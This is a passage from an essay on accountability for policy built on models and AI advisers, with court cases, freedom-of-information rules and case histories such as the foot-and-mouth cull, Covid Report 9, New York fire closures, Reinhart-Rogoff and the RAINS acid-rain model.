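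The victims of both scandals had letters and debts they could show to journalists and members of parliament, so reformers understandably concentrated on preventing wrong decisions about people like them. But in both countries the individual decisions came from a general policy, which years of appeals failed to correct.

### The defence of the present arrangement

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that strategic decisions already have their own forms of accountability. Voters can remove a minister whose reform leaves 40,000 people with neither support nor work, without knowing which adviser produced the estimate. Parliament can question the minister or change the law; in *Bates*, either House could have annulled the order on solicitors' fees. Auditors can examine whether the reform achieved its aims. Because ministers answer for the results whatever advice they received, they have a reason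 to check that advice themselves.

More procedure would also have drawbacks. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes how officials recently took three years to revise one number, the American limit on fine particles in the air. They received 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Long procedures probably help industries with lawyers more than they help people claiming benefits.

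Courts can help with this defence by reviewing the evidence behind a rule. The leading example for policy models is *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set new limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations. It could have required every new plant to remove 90% of the gas, but it allowed plants with low emissions to remove as little as 70%. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the 90% requirement for every new plant.

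The EPA defended the variable standard with an economic model of the electricity industry. The model predicted that national emissions in 1995 would be about 20.6 million tons under either standard, but that the variable one would cost half a billion dollars a year less. This was because it assumed that power companies minimise their costs. If new plants were expensive to run, companies would keep dirtier old ones going for longer, cancelling out the benefit of the stricter standard.

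The Sierra Club called this a "perverse hypothesis" and also disputed the model's assumptions about oil prices and nuclear power. The EPA reran the model with higher oil prices and less nuclear capacity. This time the uniform standard produced 100,000 fewer tons of emissions but cost $1.8 billion more. The agency kept its choice, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it. The judges accepted that such models are "subject to manipulation" and that slightly adjusting a key assumption can drastically change their results, but they were satisfied because the EPA had published the data and assumptions, responded to comments, admitted uncertainty and kept responsibility for the decision with the agency "rather than the computer".

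A court can also reject a model. In *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), another federal appeals court reviewed the EPA's use of a computer model to set sulphur dioxide limits for two power plants near Cleveland. According to a summary by the Environmental Law Reporter (1986), the agency had not checked the model's predictions against air quality measurements at the plants. The court found the EPA's reliance on the model arbitrary, refusing to simply defer to the agency on a technical matter.

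An American agency that based a rule on a language model's employment estimate might do badly under these standards. The judges in *Costle* expected an agency to give a "complete analytic defense of its model". The EPA could change the oil price in its model and show how the results changed, but an agency with only a language model's figure could not. The estimate would at least get more scrutiny than the AI laws now require, so this part of the defence is fairly strong wherever a court reviews such a public record.

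### What each check needs

Courts review only what the agency puts in the record. While the EPA was finishing the power plant rule, its officials met the president and White House staff and kept no public note of the discussion. The D.C. Circuit found this lawful because the agency did not rely on any information from the meeting to justify the rule. The judges conceded that undisclosed pressure from a president could lead an agency to a different outcome that the record still supported, and that courts could not police this. An AI adviser could have a similar effect if it suggested which three options an agency should study. The agency could then publish an excellent analysis of all three that didn't show where the list came from or what other options it might have included.

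Judges also have limited technical knowledge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* observes that they often ask whether a decision is plausible rather than whether it is correct, and quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical case about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Many strategic decisions, such as setting a budget or going to war, do not go through rulemaking.

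Voters can hold a government accountable for a policy without a record of the advice behind it, but only if they notice a result and connect it with the policy before they next vote. The effect of a new threshold on employment may take years to measure, and a recession in the meantime could hide it. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes a similar delay with AI systems that run city services. Residents complain to politicians about the results long after the people who designed and authorised the system set its priorities. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible outcomes but not to those earlier choices. His argument applies most directly to systems that act continuously with little human approval. A minister who receives written advice still has a clear opportunity to reject what it states, but not what it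 omits.

A parliamentary committee has no reason to ask about an AI adviser unless it knows that officials used one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* distinguishes knowing who is responsible for a decision from understanding the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind it. Ministerial responsibility provides only the first. In the United States, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* similarly concentrated responsibility in one elected person by ending Congress's ability to shield expert agencies from removals by the president.

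Auditors and inquiries need the most information. They would need the adviser's output, later employment data, and evidence of how the minister used the estimate, such as notes from the meeting where the minister approved the threshold.

### Confidential advice

Even if these records exist, agencies may be able to keep them secret. Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal memos that they would not have to disclose in litigation. These include opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, which agencies can generally withhold for up to 25 years. The exemption usually does not cover purely factual material that an agency can separate from the advice. A requester could call the employment estimate a factual finding, while the agency could argue that it was inseparable from the officials' deliberations.

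In the United Kingdom, section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information about the formulation or development of government policy, but a department must still disclose it unless the public interest favours secrecy. Once the government has decided on a policy, the exemption no longer covers statistical information used as background to the decision. A forecast from a conventional policy model is arguably statistical information. It is less clear whether a number that a language model produced without a separate calculation is too. The AI adviser's list of options and its recommendation would not qualify.

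The usual argument for this secrecy is that officials give franker advice in private. That is a weak reason to protect an AI adviser's output, because frank advice can't damage an AI's career. It is a better reason to protect the questions officials typed, which can reveal the unpopular options the minister was considering. Unfortunately, outsiders often need the questions to understand the answers.

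The Robodebt commission thought Australia's government was too secretive and recommended repealing the exemption for cabinet documents in its freedom of information law, but the government declined. Auditors can sometimes work despite such secrecy. Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to see departments' documents, including many that the public cannot obtain, although the law bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives. It could not object to a minister's wish to spend less on a benefit, but it could examine where the employment estimate came from if the department had kept the adviser's output.

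## Case records: models that shaped national and city policy

There are still few public records of AI advice behind a particular policy, but governments have relied on conventional policy models for decades. In the five cases below, inquiries, scientific papers and released files show a good deal about what a model contributed, what else influenced the decision-makers, who could check the model and how long a fault or dispute took to surface. The first four ended in controversy. In the fifth, a European negotiation over acid rain, the people who used the model had helped to build and check it.

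### Foot-and-mouth disease, 2001

Foot-and-mouth is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. When British vets confirmed an outbreak on 20 February 2001, at least 57 farms were already infected. By the end of September the authorities had slaughtered over four million animals to control it and over two million more for welfare reasons, mostly because movement bans had left them stranded without grazing. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) put the cost at more than £3 billion to the public sector and £5 billion to the private sector.

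The traditional response to foot and mouth disease is to kill the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", which are farms that vets judge, case by case, to have been exposed. By March 2001 vets and slaughter teams could not keep up. On 11 March the agriculture minister told the BBC he was "absolutely certain" that the disease was under control, while more than 40,000 carcasses lay rotting in Cumbria. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), the report of the government's Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, concluded that the disease was already out of control by any reasonable measure.

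A team at Imperial College London had meanwhile fitted a mathematical model of transmission between farms to the case data. According to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*, the team concluded that the best policy was to slaughter sick animals within 24 hours and then cull livestock in a ring around each infected farm. On 23 March the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, announced a similar policy. Slaughter teams would kill all susceptible animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours, whether or not the animals looked ill. The killing on neighbouring farms became known as the contiguous cull and took effect on 27 March. Scientists elsewhere could not read the model in a journal until mid-April.

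On 24 March, King set up a Science Group to advise on the epidemic. It first met two days later, after the government had already announced the contiguous cull. The group included three teams of modellers, as well as virologists, vets and logisticians. The National Audit Office found that advice arising from the group's discussions played a leading part in later slaughter policy. The ministry's chief scientist, who was a member, thought the group needed a wider range of sciences.

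*Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (Donaldson, 2016) is an insider's account. Donaldson ran the Pirbright Laboratory, which diagnosed the disease, and he and Paul Kitching were the group's two Pirbright specialists. He recalls that for long periods they were "spectators to discussions between the modellers". They accepted the 24-hour target because earlier outbreaks supported it, but strongly opposed the contiguous cull. Cattle, sheep and pigs differ greatly in how much virus they emit and how much it takes to infect them, but Donaldson says the Imperial model did not account for which species a farm kept. He adds that it treated a whole herd as infected at once and as emitting the maximum amount of virus until slaughter, which exaggerated the risk to neighbours.

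Some of the modellers' caution disappeared when others described their work. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) compares King's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry with a scientific paper about the same modelling. King told MPs that the modelling projected "what the outcome would be" under different control measures, whereas the scientific paper presented the model as a way to explore the measures' expected impact. King gave this evidence after the epidemic, so it does not show what he told ministers in March.

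Ministers were also under pressure from rotting carcasses, hostile news coverage and an approaching general election, which they had to postpone. They did not always follow scientific advice. Donaldson says the Science Group unanimously favoured vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria, but the government dropped the idea because the farmers' union and the food industry objected. Culling animals on neighbouring farms may have been easier to accept because it extended what the ministry was already doing.

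Critics of the contiguous cull rely mainly on its timing. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Destructive tension*, argue that traditional methods had controlled the spread of infection seven days before the cull began. Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Parallels, differences and lessons*, note that new cases started to fall before the extra culling had time to work. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, describe a policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models" and accuse its supporters of scientific opportunism. Kitching and Donaldson had lost the argument inside the Science Group, so neither was neutral, but that does not affect the dates.

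The cull might still have shortened the epidemic after its peak, even if it did not cause the peak. Cases continued until 30 September. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry called the decision-making "haphazard and messy" but credited the culls with helping to control the disease.

Several modellers defended the policy in Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, though not as a point-by-point reply to Kitching. They used a later version of a model that another team had developed during the epidemic. Unlike the model Donaldson described, this one distinguishes between species. In simplified notation, infected farm $i$ infects farm $j$ at the rate

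$$r_{ij} = \Big(\sum_s S_s N_{s,j}^{\,p_s}\Big)\Big(\sum_s T_s N_{s,i}^{\,q_s}\Big)K(d_{ij})$$

where $N_{s,i}$ is the number of animals of species $s$ on farm $i$, and $S_s$ and $T_s$ measure how easily that species catches and transmits the virus. The powers $p_s$ and $q_s$ adjust for herd size, and $K$ gives the effect of the distance $d_{ij}$ between the farms. In the simulations, culling all neighbouring farms meant that fewer farms lost their livestock overall. The policy still helped when slaughter teams chose the neighbours at lowest risk, as they seem to have done in 2001, when they killed mostly sheep although cattle farms were more dangerous.

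This evidence does support the cull, but it is less independent than it looks. Tildesley and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from the 2001 epidemic and found that the best amount of culling depends on how far and how fast the virus travels. If the model overestimates spread between neighbouring farms, it will also overestimate the benefit of culling on those farms. On a web page, modellers at the University of Warwick predict that the outbreak would have been much larger and longer if only animals on infected farms had been killed. But that scenario also leaves out the culling of dangerous contacts, which the critics supported.

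The Independent's *Missed warnings and panic spending* reported that 1.2 million animals died on farms neighbouring confirmed cases and that an estimated 70% of them were free of the disease. These figures do not settle the matter either, because killing uninfected animals can still slow an epidemic by leaving the virus fewer farms to reach.

Farmers had little opportunity to challenge any of this before most of the culling was over. According to Sumption and colleagues, the automatic culls continued largely unchecked until 21 June, when the High Court spared a pig called Grunty.

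### Imperial College's Report 9, 2020

Sumption and colleagues observe that alarming forecasts from one modelling group seem to have influenced decisions most in both 2001 and 2020. Neil Ferguson, first author of Imperial's foot-and-mouth paper, also led the team that published Report 9 on 16 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

The team's simulation, later released as CovidSim, assigns each simulated person to a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. It then calculates at each step who infects whom. Report 9 assumed that an infected person would initially infect about 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. It gave projections for three kinds of policy:

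- With no control measures and no change in behaviour, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.
- With "mitigation", meaning isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and distancing for people over 70, deaths would roughly halve. Demand for intensive care would still be at least eight times what hospitals could supply in an emergency.
- With "suppression", which added distancing for everyone and the closure of schools and universities, between 5,600 and 48,000 people would die in Great Britain over two years.

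On the day of publication, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people to avoid non-essential contact. A legally enforced lockdown followed a week later.

The government had other sources besides the published Report 9. Ferguson sat on its scientific advisory group for emergencies, and the public inquiry into the pandemic has since released Imperial College London's *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a paper on similar questions dated 6 March. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built a separate model and projected about 350,000 UK deaths without control measures. Ministers could also see hospitals in northern Italy running out of beds. Report 9 was the most famous of these warnings, but nobody can cleanly separate its influence from that of the others.

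Outsiders could read the report immediately but could not run the model. Ferguson wrote on Twitter that the model was thousands of lines of undocumented C code, which he had written more than 13 years earlier for influenza. Imperial released a tidied version in late April, after software engineers from Microsoft and elsewhere worked on it. Critics soon found that two runs with identical settings, including the starting point for the random numbers, could give different results, and some called on the government to discard the model.

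That was a defect, but it had little practical effect. In late May Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge scientist who runs a scheme for checking research code, reran the analysis and got numbers mostly within 5% of those in Report 9. His check showed that the code produced the published results, but not that the assumptions were right. A team at the University of Edinburgh reported in October that the model would have forecast the first wave well if Imperial had assumed that each infected person infected about 3.5 others, instead of 2.4.

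In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) carried out the first thorough sensitivity analysis of the model, measuring how much its results changed when its inputs changed. They narrowed its 940 parameters to the 19 that most affected the results, then ran the simulation thousands of times while varying those 19 together. About two-thirds of the variation came from three inputs: the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The model could magnify uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300%, so a 10% uncertainty in the inputs might become roughly 30% in the projected deaths. It also matched the observed deaths poorly.

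This analysis would probably not have changed the decision in March 2020. If the best mitigation package left intensive care eight times over capacity, a threefold error would still have left hospitals overwhelmed. The figures for suppression were much less reliable. By 12 June the UK had recorded 41,481 deaths, close to the top of a range meant to cover two years. Sumption and colleagues also point out that modellers had assumed cases doubled every five days, as reported from Wuhan, when British deaths were doubling every three. This may have contributed to a late lockdown. These errors made the epidemic look slower and easier to suppress than it was, whereas public critics mostly accused Report 9 of exaggerating the danger.

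The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took a similar view of the government's response. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) reports the inquiry's conclusion that ministers did "too little too late" and that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The inquiry also found that by mid-March the government had "clear and compelling advice" about the loss of life to come. A comment piece attacking the inquiry (UnHerd, 2025) attributes that advice to Imperial's models. If that attribution is right, the inquiry faulted ministers for reacting too slowly to the models rather than for trusting them too much.

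The inquiry has left an unusually full record. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) gives his account of the modelling and comes with 384 exhibits, but he signed it more than three years after the decision.

### Fire companies in New York, 1972

Alarms to New York's fire department rose rapidly in the late 1960s. In 1968 the department began a joint project with analysts from RAND, a research organisation best known for its military studies. The analysts worked through a new body, the New York City-Rand Institute. The city wanted to know how many fire companies it needed, where to put them and how many to send to each alarm.

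Ideally the analysts would have predicted how many deaths and how much damage each arrangement would cause. Serious fires are too rare and varied for that to be easy. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, therefore discuss using internal measures of performance as stand-ins for the outcomes that the city cared about. The main stand-in was response time. The institute's analysts found that the average distance a fire engine travels in a region is approximately

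$$D \approx k\sqrt{\frac{A}{N-b}}$$

where $A$ is the region's area, $N$ is its number of companies, $b$ is the average number already busy at other fires and $k$ is a constant that depends on the street layout.

The formula implies that closing a company raises the average distance only slightly where many are free. If a region has ten companies, closing one raises the average distance by about 7% when two are usually busy and by about 15% when six are, even before the remaining companies take on extra work. The results therefore depend heavily on accurate figures for how busy the companies are.

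The UFOA, a union of New York fire officers with an obvious interest in keeping companies open, has described how this reasoning led to closures. Analysts looked for areas with "favorable response times", where response times would still be as good as in other areas with the same hazard rating after the city closed a company. In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others, according to the project's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. But stations may be close together because an area has many fires, and the short journeys then make it look as if the area has more companies than it needs.

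RAND was open about some of the limits of its methods. Its *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* states that the model gives only a general picture of how many companies each region should have and cannot evaluate particular locations in detail. Choosing which station to close required further analysis and also involved politics. In his 2010 book *The Fires*, the journalist Joe Flood reports that the fire chief made analysts rerun models when he disliked the results. The city was also short of money, especially after its fiscal crisis of 1975, and would probably have cut fire services somewhere even without a model.

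During the 1970s, fires destroyed large parts of the South Bronx. The researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and published detailed attacks on them in 1977. The modellers replied in *Management Science* in 1980 with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complaining that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years and were not addressing the paper under discussion. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Wallace and Wallace (2017) still blame the fires largely on the cuts that the institute recommended.

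Nearly 50 years later, there is still no agreed verdict. An account published by the City University of New York blames faulty fire department data and consultants who did not question it, as well as mass emigration from the Bronx and other causes. Green and Kolesar consider the period's research on emergency services a considerable success and note that New York put many of the models into practice. Kolesar had helped develop the fire models. The 1972 closures affected fewer than 2% of the city's fire companies, so they seem too small to explain the destruction of the South Bronx by themselves. Later cuts could have mattered more, but many landlords and residents were also leaving by then, so the effect of slower fire engines is hard to isolate.

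### Debt and growth, 2010

In January 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff circulated *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They had sorted years of data from 20 advanced economies by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP), a country's yearly output. The economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, but grew at all lower levels of debt. The result was a table of averages rather than a simulation model, but politicians used it like a forecast.

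The paper's result reached policymakers through speeches, newspapers and citations, without any formal advisory process. In *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, Pollin names the US congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, among those who cited the result. Pollin was one of its main critics, so he had a reason to stress its influence. The paper probably did more to justify spending cuts than to cause them, since Osborne's party had already been promising an "age of austerity" in 2009 and the Greek debt crisis frightened many governments in 2010.

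The published paper did not include the working spreadsheet, so economists who wanted to check the calculation had to try to reproduce it without one. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce the averages, and his teachers at first assumed he had made a mistake. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet at the start of April 2013. By 15 April he and two of his teachers had published a paper about it.

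Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, found that average growth above the 90% threshold was actually 2.2%, not −0.1%. They identified three problems. A spreadsheet formula had missed five countries at the end of a list. The analysis also left out some early post-war years in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had combined high debt with growth. The third problem was the way in which Reinhart and Rogoff combined the countries:

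$$\bar g_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \bar g_c \qquad\qquad \bar g_{\text{by year}} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,\bar g_c}{\sum_c n_c}$$

Here $\bar g_c$ is country $c$'s average growth during its high-debt years, $n_c$ is the number of those years and $C$ is the number of countries. Reinhart and Rogoff used the first formula, and Herndon and colleagues used the second. After the omissions, New Zealand had only one high-debt year left, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Under the first formula, that year counted for a seventh of the overall average, as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years combined, when growth averaged 2.4%. It pulled the overall average down by about 1.1 percentage points.

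Most of the distortion in the negative growth figure came from the omitted years and the weighting. The Excel error lowered the average by only about 0.3 points, although the World Economic Forum's guide, like many newspapers, blamed it for the negative result. An automated check can catch a formula that skips five rows, but deciding whether one year in New Zealand should count as much as 19 in Britain requires judgement. Equal weighting has some justification, since it stops countries with long periods of high debt from dominating the result, but readers needed to know how much depended on it.

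Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error. They denied selectively omitting data, saying they had not yet had reliable data for the missing years, and defended their weighting. They also pointed out that the corrected figures still showed slower growth at high debt, with 3.2% growth for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP and 2.2% above that. But the corrected figures no longer showed the sudden drop at 90% that had made the paper so useful in speeches. Neither version shows that debt causes slow growth, because slow growth also raises debt.

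### Acid rain in Europe, 1980s and 1990s

Sulphur from power stations in one European country can fall as acid rain in another. In 1985 a group of governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% each. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model. An equal cut is simple to negotiate, but it ignores where a tonne of sulphur does more harm and where it costs more to remove.

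For the next agreement, negotiators used the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS. Researchers developed it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which scientific bodies from both sides of the Cold War had founded. Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, in *Acidification in Europe*, describe two ways of using it. An analyst could start with a plan for reducing emissions and calculate its cost and effects, or could start with an environmental target and look for the best distribution of cuts across Europe. In simplified form, the second calculation is

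$$\min_{E_1,\dots,E_n}\ \sum_i c_i(E_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_{ij}E_i + b_j \le L_j \ \text{ for every area } j$$

where $E_i$ is country $i$'s emissions, $c_i$ is the cost of holding them to that level, $t_{ij}$ is the share that lands in area $j$, $b_j$ is background deposition and $L_j$ is the deposition limit for that area.

Groups outside the modelling team were responsible for each part of this calculation. National experts mapped how much acid their soils and lakes could tolerate, and governments could correct the figures for their own energy use and costs. A joint European monitoring programme estimated how sulphur travelled between countries. The designers had planned for this kind of use from the start. They wanted analysts and potential users to design the model together, kept its components simple and separate, and tried to make uncertainty explicit. A task force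 of national representatives also compared the results with those of two rival models, one British and one Swedish.

The process gave people with opposing interests a reason and an opportunity to look for mistakes before the decision. A country that faced an expensive cut would examine the assumptions behind it. The negotiations also involved a lot of bargaining, although Hordijk and Amann (2007), who led the work on RAINS at different times, describe a common belief among scientists that a convincing forecast of damage should be enough to make governments act. The sulphur protocol signed in Oslo in 1994 set different cuts for different countries, but several governments accepted smaller cuts than those in the model's solution or took longer to reach them. Britain, for example, promised a 50% cut by 2000 and 80% only by 2010.

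RAINS still shaped what the negotiators considered. It took each country's pattern of energy use as given, so it could compare ways of cleaning up power stations but did not by itself include using less electricity as an option. Joint checking can correct a model's numbers without anyone questioning what the model leaves out. Countries also participated unevenly. Spain largely followed the process and tended to see the resulting policy as a constraint. Much of the favourable history also comes from people who built the model. Even so, the European Commission commissioned an outside review of RAINS in 2004, before using it for new air-quality policy, and no dispute comparable to those in the other four cases seems to have followed the Oslo agreement.

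### Delay, selection and missing comparisons

The cases are most useful for showing how errors escape notice and what eventually exposes them. The table gives one detailed challenge for each case, but some people had objected earlier, especially in the foot-and-mouth disease case.

| Case | Model influences policy | Detailed challenge or check | Delay | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
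| Contiguous cull | March 2001 | Kitching and colleagues, 2006 | About five years | Critics had specialist knowledge and had sat on the Science Group |
| Report 9 | March 2020 | Public criticism of the code, May 2020 | About seven weeks | Imperial released the code |
| New York fire companies | November 1972 | The Wallaces' publications, 1977 | More than four years | Outsiders obtained RAND's reports |
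| Debt and growth | From early 2010 | Herndon and colleagues, April 2013 | About three years | Reinhart and Rogoff shared their spreadsheet |
| RAINS | 1994 protocol | Checks by national experts during the negotiations | None | Governments supplied and reviewed the data |

Access to the working files made a large difference. With the spreadsheet, Herndon needed about two weeks to expose an error that had gone uncorrected for three years. But access was not enough in 2001, when two specialists objected inside the advisory group and the policy went ahead anyway. They also needed someone with the authority to make the modellers answer them.

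Nobody can calculate from these cases how often models mislead governments, because failures leave much better records than successes. In March 2001, scientists at the agriculture ministry used their own computer models to make a tentative forecast of 1,000 to 2,000 foot-and-mouth cases in total. The final number was 2,026. A minister later told MPs that the ministry's model, InterSpread, had been accurate about the epidemic's size (Hansard, *Foot and Mouth*). Few people remember this, and no inquiry needed to explain it. Some failures come to light only because they harm a powerful party, as when a rail company challenged Britain's flawed franchise competition in 2012. Modellers' own histories have the opposite bias, since they tend to describe the projects that worked.

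The records also cannot show what governments would have decided without the models. New York might have closed the same fire companies to save money, and Osborne wanted to cut spending before he read about the 90% threshold. Investigators who try to estimate what would have happened usually need another model. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths came from work by Ferguson's own team. Two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact.

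## Critiques and defences of policymaking by model

Most disputes in these cases were about particular faults, such as a skipped row in a spreadsheet. Other critics have asked why governments rely on models at all, and whether a model adds anything to its assumptions.

### Why officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often use numbers because other people do not trust their judgement. His book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) describes professionals who lacked the standing to make exceptions and followed impersonal rules instead. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) describes the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, attacked the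 Corps's figures in congressional hearings, and it had to explain its methods in detail.

The worst fight was over a dam on the Kings River in California. The Corps wanted it for flood control, and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted it for irrigation. Under a presidential directive, the project was to go to the agency whose purpose brought more benefit. But each agency measured benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. The fight lasted more than a decade and pushed the government towards uniform methods.

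Porter argues that economists could influence decisions only as long as they seemed to have no discretion, which he calls power "grounded in a presumption of impotence". He doesn't conclude that they had seized power. A minister who cites a model can get similar protection by seeming to have no discretion, because critics then have to dispute the calculation.

Porter acknowledges that rules also protect people from officials. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, he and Florin discuss a welfare system in which a few individuals hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Porter thinks they may favour people close to them, and that such a system is especially bad for anyone they see as different. Informal judgement has a poor record too. *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book, blames Britain's mad cow epidemic largely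 on government complacency, including a failure to create a database of affected herds. Porter's history explains why officials like numbers, but not how to tell whether a particular number is wrong.

### Results that were already in the assumptions

Bill Keepin found a way to test whether a model's calculations had contributed anything to its results. In 1981 he joined the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis to study its models of the world's energy supply. The institute had just finished a seven-year energy study that involved more than 140 scientists and cost about $6.5 million. Its report, *Energy in a Finite World*, made projections up to 2030. One widely publicised conclusion implied that the world would have to build a nuclear power station every few days for 50 years.

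Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, treated the models as a black box and compared their inputs with their outputs. For oil in a region made up mainly of western Europe, Japan and Australia, the inputs included the amount of oil in each of three price categories, a ceiling on extraction in each five-year period and a ceiling on imports. Keepin assumed that the region would extract its cheapest oil as fast as the ceiling allowed, then move on to the next category. He drew the resulting curves using a hand calculator, without solving any equations. The models' published results fell almost exactly on his curves. He got much the same result for gas, coal and uranium.

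The type of model explains why. The supply model was a linear program, which looks for the cheapest mix of energy sources within fixed limits. A much simplified version is

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_k c_k x_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k x_k = D,\qquad 0 \le x_k \le u_k$$

where $x_k$ is the energy from source $k$, $c_k$ is its cost per unit, $u_k$ is the ceiling on its use and $D$ is total demand. The solution is to use the cheapest source up to its ceiling, then the next cheapest, until supply meets demand. With at most one exception, every source ends up either unused or at its ceiling, and the ceiling is a number that an analyst typed in.

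A tiny difference in cost can also determine which energy source the model uses. The analysts assumed that conventional reactors would produce a kilowatt-year of electricity for $136 until the region ran out of cheap uranium in 2005, and for $146 after that. Fast breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run, would cost $143. This advantage of about 2%, a quarter of a century in the future, led the model to phase out conventional reactors and build breeders as fast as its limits allowed.

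In one of the scenarios for the United States and Canada, Keepin also raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal extraction by what he described as 7%. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% to zero.

Wolf Häfele, who led the energy study, replied with a colleague in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (Häfele and Rogner, 1984). They argue that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. The team had used them to keep many assumptions consistent across the world's regions, not to make forecasts, and the assumptions came from earlier stages of the research. In their view, any linear program looks trivial once someone has worked out which limits matter, and Keepin had only retraced a problem that others had already solved.

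They also found that his 7% figure was misleading because it came from comparing totals over the whole period, while the coal limit for 2030 had risen by almost 40%. When they reran the model with a 7% increase, nuclear power still supplied an average of 160 gigawatts in 2030.

Häfele and Rogner present this as a refutation, but in their own rerun, two modest changes to the inputs removed two-thirds of the 491 gigawatts of nuclear power in their original scenario for that year. They were right about Keepin's most dramatic example, but the result was fragile, as he had said. Their account of the models as a consistency check is reasonable, but it means the conclusions were only as good as the inputs, some of which the report itself called "guesstimates".

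*A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984) gave a fuller version of the critique. It appeared in *Policy Sciences* alongside a paper by the sociologist Brian Wynne on the institutional side of the study. Keepin had noted that many of the participating scientists disagreed with the scenarios, some of them strongly. The published conclusions gave no sign of this disagreement.

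### When more detail makes a model worse

Modellers often respond to criticism by adding whatever the critics say is missing. American planners of the 1960s hoped to represent whole cities, with land, housing, jobs and transport in one model. In 1973 Douglass Lee attacked these efforts in his article *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*. His targets included Jay Forrester's well-known simulation of urban growth and decay, according to Goodspeed Update's *Back to the Future for Modeling Urban Systems*.

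Lee listed seven "sins". The first, hypercomprehensiveness, meant trying to copy too complicated a system and serve too many purposes with one model. Others included needing enormous amounts of data, high cost and results too coarse to help with an actual planning decision. He concluded that the models had achieved none of their goals, and that for each goal there was either a cheaper method or a more useful question. His advice to start from a specific question has held up better than his pessimism about the future, which was excessive because computers and geographic data improved and planners in various countries now use combined models of land use and transport.

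The technical problem behind Lee's complaint is that adding a process to a model removes the error of leaving it out but introduces new parameters, whose values may be little better than guesses. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) calls the result an "uncertainty cascade". Its extreme example is a US government model of the risks of burying radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters because regulators wanted a prediction covering a million years. Yet estimates of how long water takes to seep down to the waste differed by a factor of a thousand, so the rest of the detail hardly mattered.

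The ministry in the benefit example could run into the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that 10,000 of the 40,000 people who lose the benefit would really find work. If an estimate comes from multiplying several factors together, and the errors in them are independent and fairly small, its typical percentage error is roughly

$$e \approx \sqrt{m^2 + s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}$$

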